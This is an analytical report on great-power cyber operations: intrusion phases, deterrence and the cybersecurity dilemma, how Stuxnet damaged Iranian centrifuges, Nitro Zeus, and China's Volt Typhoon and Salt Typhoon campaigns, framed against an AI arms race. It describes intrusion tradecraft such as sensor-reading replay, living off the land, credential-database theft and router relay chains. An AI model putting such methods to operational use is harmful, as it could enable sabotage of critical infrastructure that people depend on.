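# Cyber operations between great powers and the AI arms race

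## What states do inside each other's networks

A cyber operation is a state's use of computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage a target. Most are cyber espionage, in which intruders collect information from a network without disturbing how it runs. Others are pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping hidden access so that a government can disrupt the network later, in a crisis or a war. A few destroy data or equipment. Governments worry most about intrusions into critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot do without, such as power, water, transport and communications. Much of this infrastructure depends on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches.

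A few agencies do most of this work for the great powers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign electronic intelligence and helps to protect government networks. Since 2018, US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in networks, has followed a doctrine of contesting rivals continuously, including inside foreign networks. China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service, spies abroad through its own officers and private contractors. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have had a separate Cyberspace Force since April 2024. *The Cyberspace Force* (Costello, 2025) describes five regional bases that gather intelligence and another base for offensive operations. Western governments blame the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, for the blackouts that hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016.

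### The stages of an intrusion

State hackers seldom describe their methods in public, but Rob Joyce did so in a 2016 conference talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, while he was head of the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations. In *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, the security writer Bruce Schneier listed the six phases of an intrusion from Joyce's talk: reconnaissance, initial exploitation, establishing persistence, installing tools, moving laterally, and collecting, removing or exploiting what the intruders came for.

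Reconnaissance means studying the target from outside to learn who works there, what software it runs and which machines can be reached from the internet. The intruder may then get in through a stolen password, a deceptive email or a software flaw. Many intruders use flaws for which the manufacturer has already issued a fix that the network's owner never installed. Other flaws are zero-day vulnerabilities, which are unknown to those who could fix them, so no fix exists when an attacker uses them. Joyce thought these overrated, despite the attention they get in popular accounts. He told the audience that patience and focus would get an intruder into most big corporate networks without a zero-day (The Register, 2016).

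Once inside, intruders make sure they can get back in if someone restarts the machine or changes a password, and they bring in more tools. The first computer they reach is rarely the one they want, so they move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and permissions. In a power company, they may move from the office network towards the operational technology. Finally, they copy data out, delete it, or send commands to equipment.

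All this preparation is slow. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, a study of how hacking could worsen a crisis between the United States and China, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) note that Iranian hackers spent months inside the networks of the oil company Saudi Aramco before attacking, and that North Korean hackers did the same at Sony Pictures. They also cite a technical review of the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, which rated the attackers' long reconnaissance above their choice of tools. Denial-of-service attacks, such as Iran's on American banks in 2012, flood a website with traffic from outside. They need no such preparation, but they do little lasting harm.

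### Espionage or preparation for attack

Spies and saboteurs do much the same things until the last phase of an operation. Whether they want to read a power company's plans or switch off its substations, they need a way in, a way to stay, and a map of the network. American military planners call this work "operational preparation of the environment" when it is done to prepare for sabotage. A 2010 Pentagon definition of the term covers both learning how a system is set up and securing future access to it.

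A defender who discovers the intruder therefore sees a foothold, some tools and some traffic, and has to guess the purpose. The controller of a water pump holds few secrets worth stealing, so an intrusion there suggests sabotage. More frequent contact between the intruders and the code they have planted might mean that an attack is near. But as Buchanan and Cunningham point out, routine spying can produce the same traffic, and an attack can come without it. The purpose can also change. Some evidence suggests that the first Ukrainian blackout began as an espionage operation. Even an honest assurance that the intruders are only spying would therefore mean little, because they could use the same access for an attack the following week.

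US officials link espionage with the potential for disruption. In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the US Department of War classes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure, as "cyberespionage" and warns in the same sentence that such campaigns could disrupt the US military in a conflict. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, testified to the Senate in March 2026 that she expected China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to keep entering American networks both for intelligence and to "create options for future disruption", according to her office's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

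The victim may also be wrong about who the intruder is. Establishing who carried out a cyber operation, known as attribution, takes time and relies on technical traces, judgements about motive and intelligence from other sources. In 1998 senior American officials feared that a series of break-ins at military networks meant Iraq was about to launch a crippling attack. The intruders were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who had done it for fun.

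### How cyber capabilities differ from tanks and missiles

Much of the theory of military competition assumes that rivals can form a rough picture of each other's forces. They count each other's tanks and missiles, and they move or test their own as signals. On that basis they try to deter each other, which means preventing an action by making the other side expect it to fail or to do them more harm than good. Cyber capabilities fit this theory badly for three reasons.

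States hide the footholds they have in each other's networks. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a state can learn what footholds a rival has only by searching its own networks or breaking into the rival's. Kello (2017), in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, observes that governments know their rivals have offensive arsenals but not how potent these are or where they are aimed. Arms control suffers too, because inspectors can hardly verify limits on code, which has almost no physical form. The consequences could be worst where nuclear weapons are involved. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that nuclear powers can reveal their arsenals because no defence would stop a strike anyway, and that this openness makes the balance of power easier to judge. If one side has secretly disabled part of the other's nuclear command system, both have reason to stand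 firm, because the attacker knows it has the upper hand but cannot say so, while the victim keeps making threats with a deterrent that may no longer work.

Cyber weapons are built for particular targets. An army can move a tank from one front to another, but Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, could not have damaged North Korean ones. Counting a state's hackers, or the software flaws it has stockpiled, is therefore a poor way to judge what it could do to a given rival on a given day. A state also has to do much of the work on a cyber attack inside the victim's network, in peacetime, whereas it develops missiles mostly on its own territory. Buchanan and Cunningham judge that a state which waits for a crisis to begin is almost certainly too late. Kello recounts that, under a plan code-named Nitro Zeus, American hackers entered Iran's financial, transport and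 air defence systems while diplomats were still trying to settle the dispute over its nuclear programme. The planners saw this as insurance, but if Iran had found the intrusions, it would have had good reason to read them as a sign of a coming war against Iran in particular. The need for prior access also makes deterrence patchy, because a state can back its threats only against networks it has already entered.

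The third difference is that revealing a cyber capability can destroy it. A state that demonstrates its access to a power grid alerts the owner, who can then repair the flaw and remove the intruders, whereas a missile test leaves the remaining missiles as dangerous as before. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations, unlike nuclear weapons, are better used than threatened. Cyber capabilities decay even when they are kept secret, because an ordinary software update may close a way in, so estimates of a rival's strength soon go out of date. Smeets, in *A Matter of Time*, suggests that this short life favours great powers and may help explain why states use networks far more for spying than for attacks.

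The loss need not be immediate or total. Hall and Rowe, in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, point out that the victim must first detect the attack, find the flaw, analyze the code, and then write and install a repair. A commentary in War on the Rocks proposes that the challenger privately show the other government one weakness in that government's systems, so that it infers the challenger has worse ones in reserve. That might work once or twice, but the challenger would lose one capability each time, and the other government would still have to take the rest on trust.

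Doubts about attribution weaken deterrence further. If the victim has a 40 per cent chance of identifying the right culprit, a penalty of 100 million dollars has an expected cost to the attacker of only 40 million. Many strategists have concluded from such arguments that deterrence does not work in cyberspace. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, tested this claim with a wargame that 1,090 players played in 394 games. Players first chose an action, then received any threats from other players, and could then change their minds. The researchers could therefore observe threats stopping planned attacks, which the historical record almost never shows. Players preparing a cyber operation backed down about as often as those preparing a conventional attack. However, threats of cyber retaliation worked less well than nuclear threats, and players made far fewer threats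 to deter cyber operations than to deter conventional attacks. A game cannot reproduce the pressures on a real government, but the results suggest that deterrence fails in cyberspace partly because states often do not try it.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, argues that a state can secretly prepare inside a rival's networks without aggressive intentions. He starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientists John Herz and Robert Jervis developed during the Cold War: steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind, so that both may end up less safe. Jervis thought the danger greatest when neither side can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones and the offence-defence balance favours attackers, meaning that attacking takes less effort than defending.

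Buchanan argues that a state that wants the option of a cyber attack in a future war must enter its rival's networks well in advance. A state that wants only to defend itself also has reason to enter them, he argues, because the best information about coming intrusions is on the intruders' own machines. A state that discovers an intrusion cannot be sure whether its purpose is attack or defense, so it treats the intrusion as a threat and responds, perhaps with intrusions of its own.

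The second step is the least obvious, and Buchanan supports it with NSA documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The agency's defenders asked Tailored Access Operations for help against a group of Chinese hackers. Its operators traced the hackers and broke into five of the computers they worked from. There they found the group's tools, source code and information on future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. Defenders could use all of this to block the next attempt. If the Chinese side had noticed the American intrusion, it would have had no proof that the purpose was defensive.

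Buchanan fears that such a discovery could lead to escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as a move from cyber operations to armed force. He and Cunningham later described how this could happen. For example, two military aircraft might collide and set off a political crisis. Both governments would then search their networks harder than usual and find more intrusions. One of them might discover an intruder in a military command network, be unable to rule out an imminent attack, and strike first, although the other side may only have been doing routine spying. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, considers intrusions into nuclear systems the most dangerous, because a government might fear that it must use its weapons or lose them.

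Several scholars challenged Buchanan's argument in a review symposium, *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), by Nye, Kollars and colleagues. Jon Lindsay accepted the account of how hacking works but doubted that it leads to war. States that had suffered serious intrusions had mostly responded with sanctions, covert measures or nothing. An attack also exposes access that is valuable for spying, which gives states a reason not to attack, and a government that discovers how deeply a rival has penetrated its forces may prefer concessions to a war it now expects to lose. Rebecca Slayton disputed the common belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. She argued that the balance depends on the particular pair of adversaries, because an isolated network in a hostile country is far harder to enter than an office system connected to the internet. She added that the belief helps military agencies gain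 budgets and security companies gain sales. Buchanan agreed that the balance varies between pairs of adversaries, but replied that a security dilemma requires only that leaders think attackers have the advantage, and he had found many who did.

The record so far supports Lindsay's view, though it comes from peacetime and smaller conflicts. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020, the United States and China had not faced a military crisis since either had built up offensive cyber forces, so the dangerous case remained untested. They found American policy documents that acknowledged the risk of mistaking espionage for preparation for an attack, but no evidence that China had examined that risk carefully.

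Artificial intelligence may strengthen the incentives that Buchanan described. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman 2021), a deliberately speculative forecast, considers network defences based on machine learning, which learn from data what an attack looks like. These defences have blind spots with no simple fix. An attacker may have to enter a rival's networks early to find one, perhaps while engineers are still training the system. The defender may in turn have to study the attacker's tools inside the attacker's network to prepare for a particular way of deceiving its system. Both would then break in sooner and more often, and each would have more reason to fear the other's intrusions.

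The operations and disputes that began with Stuxnet offer evidence on whether hidden access to a rival's networks changes the balance of power between states or mostly produces better spying. They also offer evidence on whether competition in cyberspace speeds up the AI race by giving each government a reason to build more capable models before its rival does.

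## Stuxnet: sabotage of a rival's nuclear programme

Stuxnet was malicious software that interfered with uranium centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, from about 2007 to 2010. It is the first cyber operation known to have damaged machinery in another country. In June 2012 the New York Times reported, citing participants, that the United States and Israel had built it in an operation code-named Olympic Games. The operation began in 2006 under President George W. Bush, who reportedly thought sabotage was the only way to keep Israel from bombing the plant. President Barack Obama later sped it up. Neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged its part.

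### How the code damaged centrifuges

A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a thin tube, called a rotor, fast enough to separate the lighter atoms, which reactors and bombs need, from the heavier ones. Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, was an old European design that broke often. Iran linked these machines in groups of 164, called cascades. Valves cut off any centrifuge that began to fail, and an exhaust valve at each stage of a cascade released excess pressure. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a study of Stuxnet's code by a German specialist in industrial control, Iran could not have kept enriching uranium without this safety system.

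The early version of Stuxnet took over the Siemens controllers, the industrial computers that opened and closed the valves in the plant's safety system. Before each attack it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop so that operators in the control room saw nothing wrong. It shut valves at both ends of the cascade, so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out. It also kept the exhaust valves closed, probably by falsifying the calibration of the pressure sensors. The rising pressure strained the rotors. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) dates this attack to late 2007 and notes that it struck only six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant.

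In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method that changed the speed of the rotors. The new code drove them from their normal 63,000 revolutions a minute towards 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About four weeks later it took fifty minutes to slow them almost to a standstill and bring them back up. A rotor vibrates violently as it passes through certain speeds and may break each time. Langner found the replayed readings only in the earlier attack, although popular accounts often describe them as part of this one. The later code suspended the plant's own control program, so the controller's memory kept the last normal speeds and any screen that displayed them would have looked normal.

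Both versions did less harm than they could have. Langner calculates that the pressure attack could have solidified the gas and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges per controller at once, but Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. The attackers chose instead to wear out the rotors. One participant told the New York Times that the planners wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence.

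### Intelligence and testing

The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so someone had to install the early version on an engineer's computer or carry it in on a USB stick, inside a file that the engineers would open with Siemens software. A Dutch engineer reportedly helped to bring it in. The 2009 version copied itself across local networks and USB sticks, using several zero-day vulnerabilities and stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost their direct route into the plant. The new version was also far more conspicuous. It spread well beyond Natanz, and a small Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, found it in 2010.

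The attackers also needed to know the plant in detail. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a preliminary study from the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, points out that the code looked for at least 33 frequency converters of two particular makes before it attacked. These devices set motor speed. Even the international inspectors who visited Natanz regularly did not know which converters Iran used there. The attackers needed somewhere to practise too, and in January 2011 the New York Times reported that Israel had tested the code on centrifuges of the Iranian type at its Dimona nuclear complex.

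### How much damage, and how much delay

Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak in November 2009. IR-1 centrifuges normally broke at a rate of up to ten per cent a year, according to officials close to the inspectors, so Iran lost roughly a normal year's worth in a few months. One section of the plant was worst affected, with the number of cascades enriching uranium falling from 12 in June 2009 to six in November. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of that section's 18 cascades.

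Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. A batch of badly made centrifuges could have failed together, although it would be odd for them to have lasted so long first. The institute could not confirm that Natanz used the converters the code targeted, and Langner notes that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems, but only for "a limited number" of centrifuges.

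Estimates of the delay depend on what one counts. Obama administration officials reportedly put it at a year and a half to two years. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) reported that Albright's institute concluded in February 2011 that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Monthly output had risen while the centrifuges were failing, though it stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce. Both judgements can be right if Iran would otherwise have installed and run many more centrifuges, but no one can know how many. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* reported that the institute also pointed out that replacing the broken machines used up a limited stock of spares.

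Supporters of the operation could still argue that even a modest delay was valuable if the operation helped persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz while sanctions and negotiations took effect. Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015, but Stuxnet was one of several pressures, and the published record is not enough to measure how much it contributed.

### Lindsay's argument

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay argued that Stuxnet was evidence against three beliefs held by many officials and scholars: that the internet favoured weak states over strong ones, that attacking was becoming easier than defending, and that anonymity undermined deterrence. Stuxnet slightly increased the power that two strong states already had over a weaker one, and it was so complex to build that few others could have done it. Lindsay also thought cyber attacks were most attractive where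 deterrence works, because states that fear open war look for something milder.

In *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014), Lindsay debates Lucas Kello, who held that cyber weapons create a dangerous range of harms between peace and war. Lindsay cites a reported $300 million that the Bush administration authorised for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum leaves out what the NSA, the CIA and Israel's Mossad had already spent on staff and equipment. Iran's defences, by contrast, were cheap and careless. Iran used default passwords and left known flaws unrepaired, and after Stuxnet was discovered, the world's security companies provided expert analysis and software fixes for free. Lindsay takes the attackers' restraint as evidence that they feared even these defences, because the operation could achieve nothing once Iran knew of it.

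In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) reached a compatible conclusion from a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet. She found that the attacker's advantage shrinks when the target is physical equipment rather than an information network, and that much depends on the skill of the organisations on each side. She also insisted on counting what an operation is worth to each government as well as what it costs. An expensive attack with modest results can still seem worthwhile to leaders who think the alternative is war.

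Langner disputes Lindsay's view of who could carry out such an attack. He accepts that the attack on Natanz was highly specific, but he considers its methods general and argues that attackers could use them on easier targets without a great power's resources. Parts of Stuxnet have become easier to copy. *How the mighty have fallen* (Amir, 2026) reports that in September 2026 someone posted a reconstruction of its source code, apparently made with the help of AI, on the public code-sharing site GitHub. But a copy of the code does not include a way into a guarded plant or a description of its equipment. Lindsay's argument is therefore stronger for well-protected sites like Natanz than for a small waterworks with its controls on the internet.

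### Nitro Zeus

While Stuxnet was sabotaging the centrifuges, the Pentagon was preparing a much larger operation, Nitro Zeus, for a war with Iran if diplomacy failed. Nitro Zeus was the plan behind the intrusions that Kello describes. Mazetti and Sanger (2016) reported in *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* that it would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and crucial parts of its power grid. Planning began as early as 2009. At its height, the plan involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel and planned spending of tens of millions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *US reportedly planned cyberattack on Iran's air defences and power grid*. It was meant to assure Obama that he had options short of full-scale war if Iran attacked the United States or its allies.

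Nitro Zeus is an early documented case of American pre-positioning, years before Washington accused China of doing the same in American infrastructure. According to SC Magazine's *U.S. drew up scenarios for Iran cyberattack in case of military aggression*, the hidden code that American hackers were to place in Iranian networks could monitor Iran's activity as well as disrupt it. American intelligence agencies drew up a separate plan to release a destructive worm in Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant built under a mountain. The Pentagon shelved Nitro Zeus after the 2015 nuclear agreement without ever carrying it out, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

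### Iran's cyber build-up

Iran set up a Cyber Defence Command in November 2010, a few months after Stuxnet became public. In August 2012, after what Buchanan and Cunningham describe as months of preparation, hackers used the Shamoon malware to erase data on about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Oil production continued, but the company had to cut its offices off from the internet. American officials blamed Iran, which denied it. From late 2011 to 2013, other hackers flooded the websites of dozens of American banks and other financial firms, at times locking customers out of their accounts. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians with these attacks and accused them of working for companies hired by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

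The best evidence that Iran was retaliating is an April 2013 NSA document, later leaked by Snowden. In it, analysts wrote that intercepted communications showed the bank attacks were a response to Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. They were less direct about Shamoon, observing that Iran had suffered a similar data-wiping attack on its own oil industry in April 2012 and had shown that it could learn from others. That attack is a closer model for Shamoon than Stuxnet is, because both wiping attacks erased office computers at oil companies without touching the machinery.

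There is also good reason to think that Iran would have built up its cyber forces even without Stuxnet. Hackers calling themselves the Iranian Cyber Army hijacked Twitter's website in December 2009, half a year before anyone found Stuxnet. The mass protests of that summer had given the government a strong motive to control the internet and spy on its opponents. Sanctions on Iranian oil and banking were tightening in 2012, which could explain the choice of an oil company and banks as targets, with or without Stuxnet. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) places the operation in a longer history, in which intelligence services had used hacking since the 1980s and armed forces since the 1990s.

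Stuxnet probably accelerated Iran's cyber programme and gave Iran a grievance, but it did not start the programme. The case gives only moderate support to the idea that one state's cyber operations drive another's build-up. Iran also did not catch up with its attackers. Its 2012 operations were crude compared with Stuxnet, and its later record remains mixed even after the war of 2026. According to nuclear-news' *Iranian cyberattack on power plant was a ‘warning shot’* (2026), hackers affiliated with Iran disabled a British power facility for four days in July 2026, but the site was so small that the authorities received no reports of power cuts.

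### The limits of sabotage

Some strategists now propose to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. Anyone who tried to sabotage a strategic technology programme would face the same problems as Stuxnet's planners.

The attackers needed years to gain access and could lose it without the defender noticing. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, either of which would have made the pressure attack useless. Foreign suppliers offered one way in. Iran bought controllers from Germany and power units from Turkey, and a foreign intelligence service reportedly tampered with some of the Turkish units. A programme that makes its own equipment or checks its imports carefully gives an attacker fewer such openings.

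The need for secrecy limited the damage Stuxnet could do, because engineers would look for a cause sooner if many centrifuges broke at once. Errors in a calculation may be harder to notice than broken machines. Fountain (2026), in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear programme*, reported the discovery of malware that distorted mathematical results, probably to hold back Iran's nuclear work. A research team misled in this way could lose months on a false result, though sabotage cannot deter anyone while it stays hidden.

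The Pentagon could shelve Nitro Zeus when diplomacy succeeded, and Stuxnet's developers programmed it to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. But planners could not repair the broken rotors or recall the copies that had reached computers around the world. Albright and colleagues warned in 2010 that hostile countries might feel justified in attacking American facilities in return, perhaps with a modified version of Stuxnet's code.

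Above all, Iran could rebuild. It made IR-1 centrifuges faster than they broke, and the attack left its designs, workshops and engineers untouched. The same attack would do much more damage to a programme that depended on a few irreplaceable machines. Repeated sabotage can also harden a government's resolve. In April 2021 an explosion that many attributed to Israel cut the power at Natanz and damaged thousands of centrifuges. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, closer to weapons grade than before, and it later restricted inspectors' access.

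## Volt Typhoon: Chinese footholds in American infrastructure

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers who have been breaking into American power, water, transport and communications networks since 2019 or earlier. Nobody has publicly shown that they disrupted any of these services. US agencies believe the group is securing access now so that it could disrupt them in a crisis or war with the United States. The most likely cause of such a war is Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Unlike Stuxnet, which damaged machines in a country that could not do the same in return, Volt Typhoon involves two nuclear powers. China might benefit from its access without ever using it.

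### From Microsoft's warning to the official accusation

Microsoft (2023) disclosed the campaign in May 2023. It had found the hackers in organisations elsewhere in the United States and in Guam, a US island in the western Pacific with large air and naval bases. Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that they were developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. It also knew the group mainly for espionage and expected it to spy in these networks too. The US government issued its own warning the same month. In *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (Statecraft & Strategy, 2026), Amy McAuliffe and James Mulvenon predict that historians will treat that warning as the moment when the Chinese cyber threat matured.

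In February 2024 US agencies made a stronger accusation, saying with "high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt operational technology. The accusation appeared in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), advisory AA24-038A. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, published it jointly with the NSA, the FBI and partners that include agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. While helping victims, American investigators had confirmed break-ins mainly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater. In some networks they found signs that the hackers had kept access for at least five years.

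The case that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage rests partly on how little the hackers took. A spy who gets into a company's network normally keeps copying documents. Volt Typhoon stole passwords, studied the network and then did little except return occasionally to steal the current passwords. At one organisation the hackers probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. The files they took, such as diagrams of switchgear, relays and industrial control systems, were more useful to a saboteur than to a spy. They also tried manufacturers' default passwords on operational technology. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

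The advisory describes an intrusion at one water utility. Over nine months the hackers moved from their point of entry to a file server, then to the server that managed log-ins, and finally to one next to the operational technology. There they looked through the saved connections in a remote-login program, which potentially gave them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The advisory does not report that they opened any of these connections.

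The evidence is circumstantial. The investigators found access, passwords and plans, but they do not describe any code written to damage equipment. An intelligence service might also keep hidden access in case it became useful later. Pre-positioning is still the better explanation, because a water utility has few secrets worth five years of effort. Labels for the campaign still vary. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) calls Volt Typhoon an espionage campaign while reporting the assessment that its purpose is to cause disruption in a war over Taiwan.

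### Hiding as ordinary staff

Volt Typhoon rarely installs malware once inside a network. Its operators use programs already on the victim's computers, a practice called living off the land, and log in with stolen passwords as if they were employees. They typically enter through an internet-facing firewall or remote-access device, using a flaw the owner has not patched or a zero-day vulnerability. They then look for an administrator's password, which some victims had stored insecurely on the device itself.

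They use that password to connect to the domain controller, the server that checks everyone's log-ins, and copy its database of accounts. Windows locks the database file while the server is running, so they use a built-in backup function to make a snapshot and copy the file from there. They probably work out the passwords later on their own computers. CISA says they may in some cases have avoided using stolen accounts outside office hours, because a log-in at three in the morning could trigger an alarm.

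Antivirus software has little to detect here. Defenders have to notice unusual activity on a real employee's account, then change every password the hackers might have. But passwords change and employees leave, so the hackers must keep coming back for new passwords, and each visit gives defenders another chance to catch them.

### A small utility in Massachusetts

Nick Lawler runs the electricity and water utility in Littleton, a town of about 10,000 people north-west of Boston. On a Friday in November 2023, a caller claiming to be from the FBI told him that Chinese hackers were in his network and asked him to click on a link in his personal email. Lawler suspected a scam. According to the American Public Power Association, he rang the local FBI office to check, but was not convinced until federal agents arrived at his office on Monday morning. They told him that Littleton was one of about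 200 victims.

WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025) reports that the hackers had been inside Littleton's network since February 2023. They had come in through a firewall that the outside company managing the utility's security had not patched, though a patch was available. The utility happened to be installing sensors from Dragos on its operational technology at the time, and Dragos (2025) used them to trace the hackers moving between machines close to it. Dragos concluded that the hackers had come to collect data on the operational technology, and found that they had not taken sensitive customer information.

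Federal officials then asked Lawler to leave the hackers alone so they could watch them. He agreed, although it kept his network exposed for about another month. Afterwards Littleton rebuilt the network from scratch with CISA's help. By then the hackers had been inside for about 300 days.

Accounts differ on why the hackers got no further. MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, a summary of a trade press article, credits the separation between the utility's office network and its operational technology. But Lawler said the network was flat, meaning anyone with an administrator's password could reach all of it, and Dragos lists the mixing of office and operational traffic among the utility's problems. If Lawler is right, the hackers may not have tried to go further. CBS News reported in *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing* that with control of the water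 system, they could have poisoned the supply. To do that, they would also have had to get past the alarms and manual tests that treatment plants normally use.

It is still unclear why China would want access to Littleton's utility, which generates no power and is not part of the high-voltage grid. Tim Haugh, a retired general who led the NSA and US Cyber Command until April 2025, told CBS News that the town offered nothing of economic or intelligence value, so the access could only be for a crisis. The hackers may also have chosen Littleton because its firewall had an unrepaired flaw. A group that scans the whole country for one such flaw will find a mix of victims, including some that are useless in a war. The figure of 200 victims is therefore a poor measure of how many important systems China could disrupt.

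### Routers and the Silent Train

Volt Typhoon sends its traffic through other people's equipment, often home and small-office routers in the United States, because an American utility might well notice a log-in from China. In 2023 it used the KV Botnet, a group of hijacked routers that were mostly old Cisco and Netgear models no longer updated by their makers. Most of the owners did not know that a Chinese operation was using their routers. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes how the FBI obtained court permission in December 2023 to remove the malware remotely from hundreds of these routers and to hinder reinfection.

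Volt Typhoon had been using another system since late 2023, and used it more heavily after the FBI's operation. Black Lotus Labs, the research unit of the telecommunications company Lumen, described this system in October 2026 and calls it Silent Train. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the hackers link a few hijacked devices into a chain, work through it for about four hours on average, and then clean up and abandon it. They can build a new chain from different devices in less than two minutes. Michael Horka, who led the research, said that "there isn't one network to take down". The hackers have used more than 27 classes of device and reserve particular types for particular places in the chain.

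Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of victims, including organisations in water, energy, rail, aviation and emergency services. Others were universities, defence contractors and government bodies, which are ordinary targets for spies. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said the victims included Energy Department facilities. The researchers do not consider their list complete, and it does not show how many of these organisations China could disrupt.

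Other Chinese groups hide in the same way. In April 2026, CISA and agencies in Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere issued a joint warning about this tactic. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) mentions an earlier network, Raptor Train, that had infected more than 200,000 devices. The FBI's 2023 operation probably delayed the hackers and cost them some money, but it did not end the campaign. Silent Train is harder to dismantle than the network it replaced.

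### Salt Typhoon, an espionage campaign

Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, broke into American telephone companies, and the break-ins became public in 2024. US officials link the group to the Ministry of State Security. *Cyber Conundrum* (2026) reports that it targeted the phones of Donald Trump and J.D. Vance in the months before they won the 2024 election, and that it stole data on millions of Americans. The hackers reached the systems that phone companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps, so they may have learned which suspected Chinese agents the FBI was watching. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, a May 2026 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, states that the United States still could not be confident that it had removed the hackers.

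Salt Typhoon gives China useful intelligence, in the form of call records, every day that it remains undetected. Volt Typhoon's access to a pumping station would be of no use until a crisis. CSIS attributes Volt Typhoon to military hackers, which fits that difference. The two campaigns also call for different responses. Washington can hardly demand that China stop spying on politicians and officials, since American agencies do the same abroad, so its best responses to Salt Typhoon are encryption and better security at the phone companies. It has a stronger case against preparations to cut off civilians' water, although its own doctrine of operating inside foreign networks weakens that case too.

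The distinction between espionage and preparation for sabotage is not always firm. Hackers who can copy calls from a telephone network may also be able to shut parts of it down, and no one outside the Chinese government knows whether China would use Salt Typhoon's access only for spying during a war.

### Delaying American forces

In their annual assessment for 2023, US intelligence agencies said that if China thought a major war was imminent, it might launch cyber attacks on American infrastructure to interfere with the deployment of US forces, cause panic, and impede decisions in Washington. These aims require different kinds of access and can fail for different reasons.

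Troops and equipment from the continental United States would travel to the Pacific largely through civilian railways and ports, and many military bases buy power and water from civilian utilities. To delay the deployment, China would need working access to the terminals that load military cargo, the railways that serve them, or the software that schedules both. It would need that access shortly before the ships sailed, because an earlier attack would give the Americans time to repair the damage.

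A password change or software update could cut off the hackers' access just before China needed it. Staff might run the cranes by hand or send the cargo through another port. The attack would also warn Washington that an invasion was close, when China would want surprise. Because ships need about two weeks or more to cross the Pacific, a three-day delay at a California port might matter less than a one-day delay at an airfield in Guam or Japan. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) reports that Chinese hackers have already entered networks that support American forces in the region.

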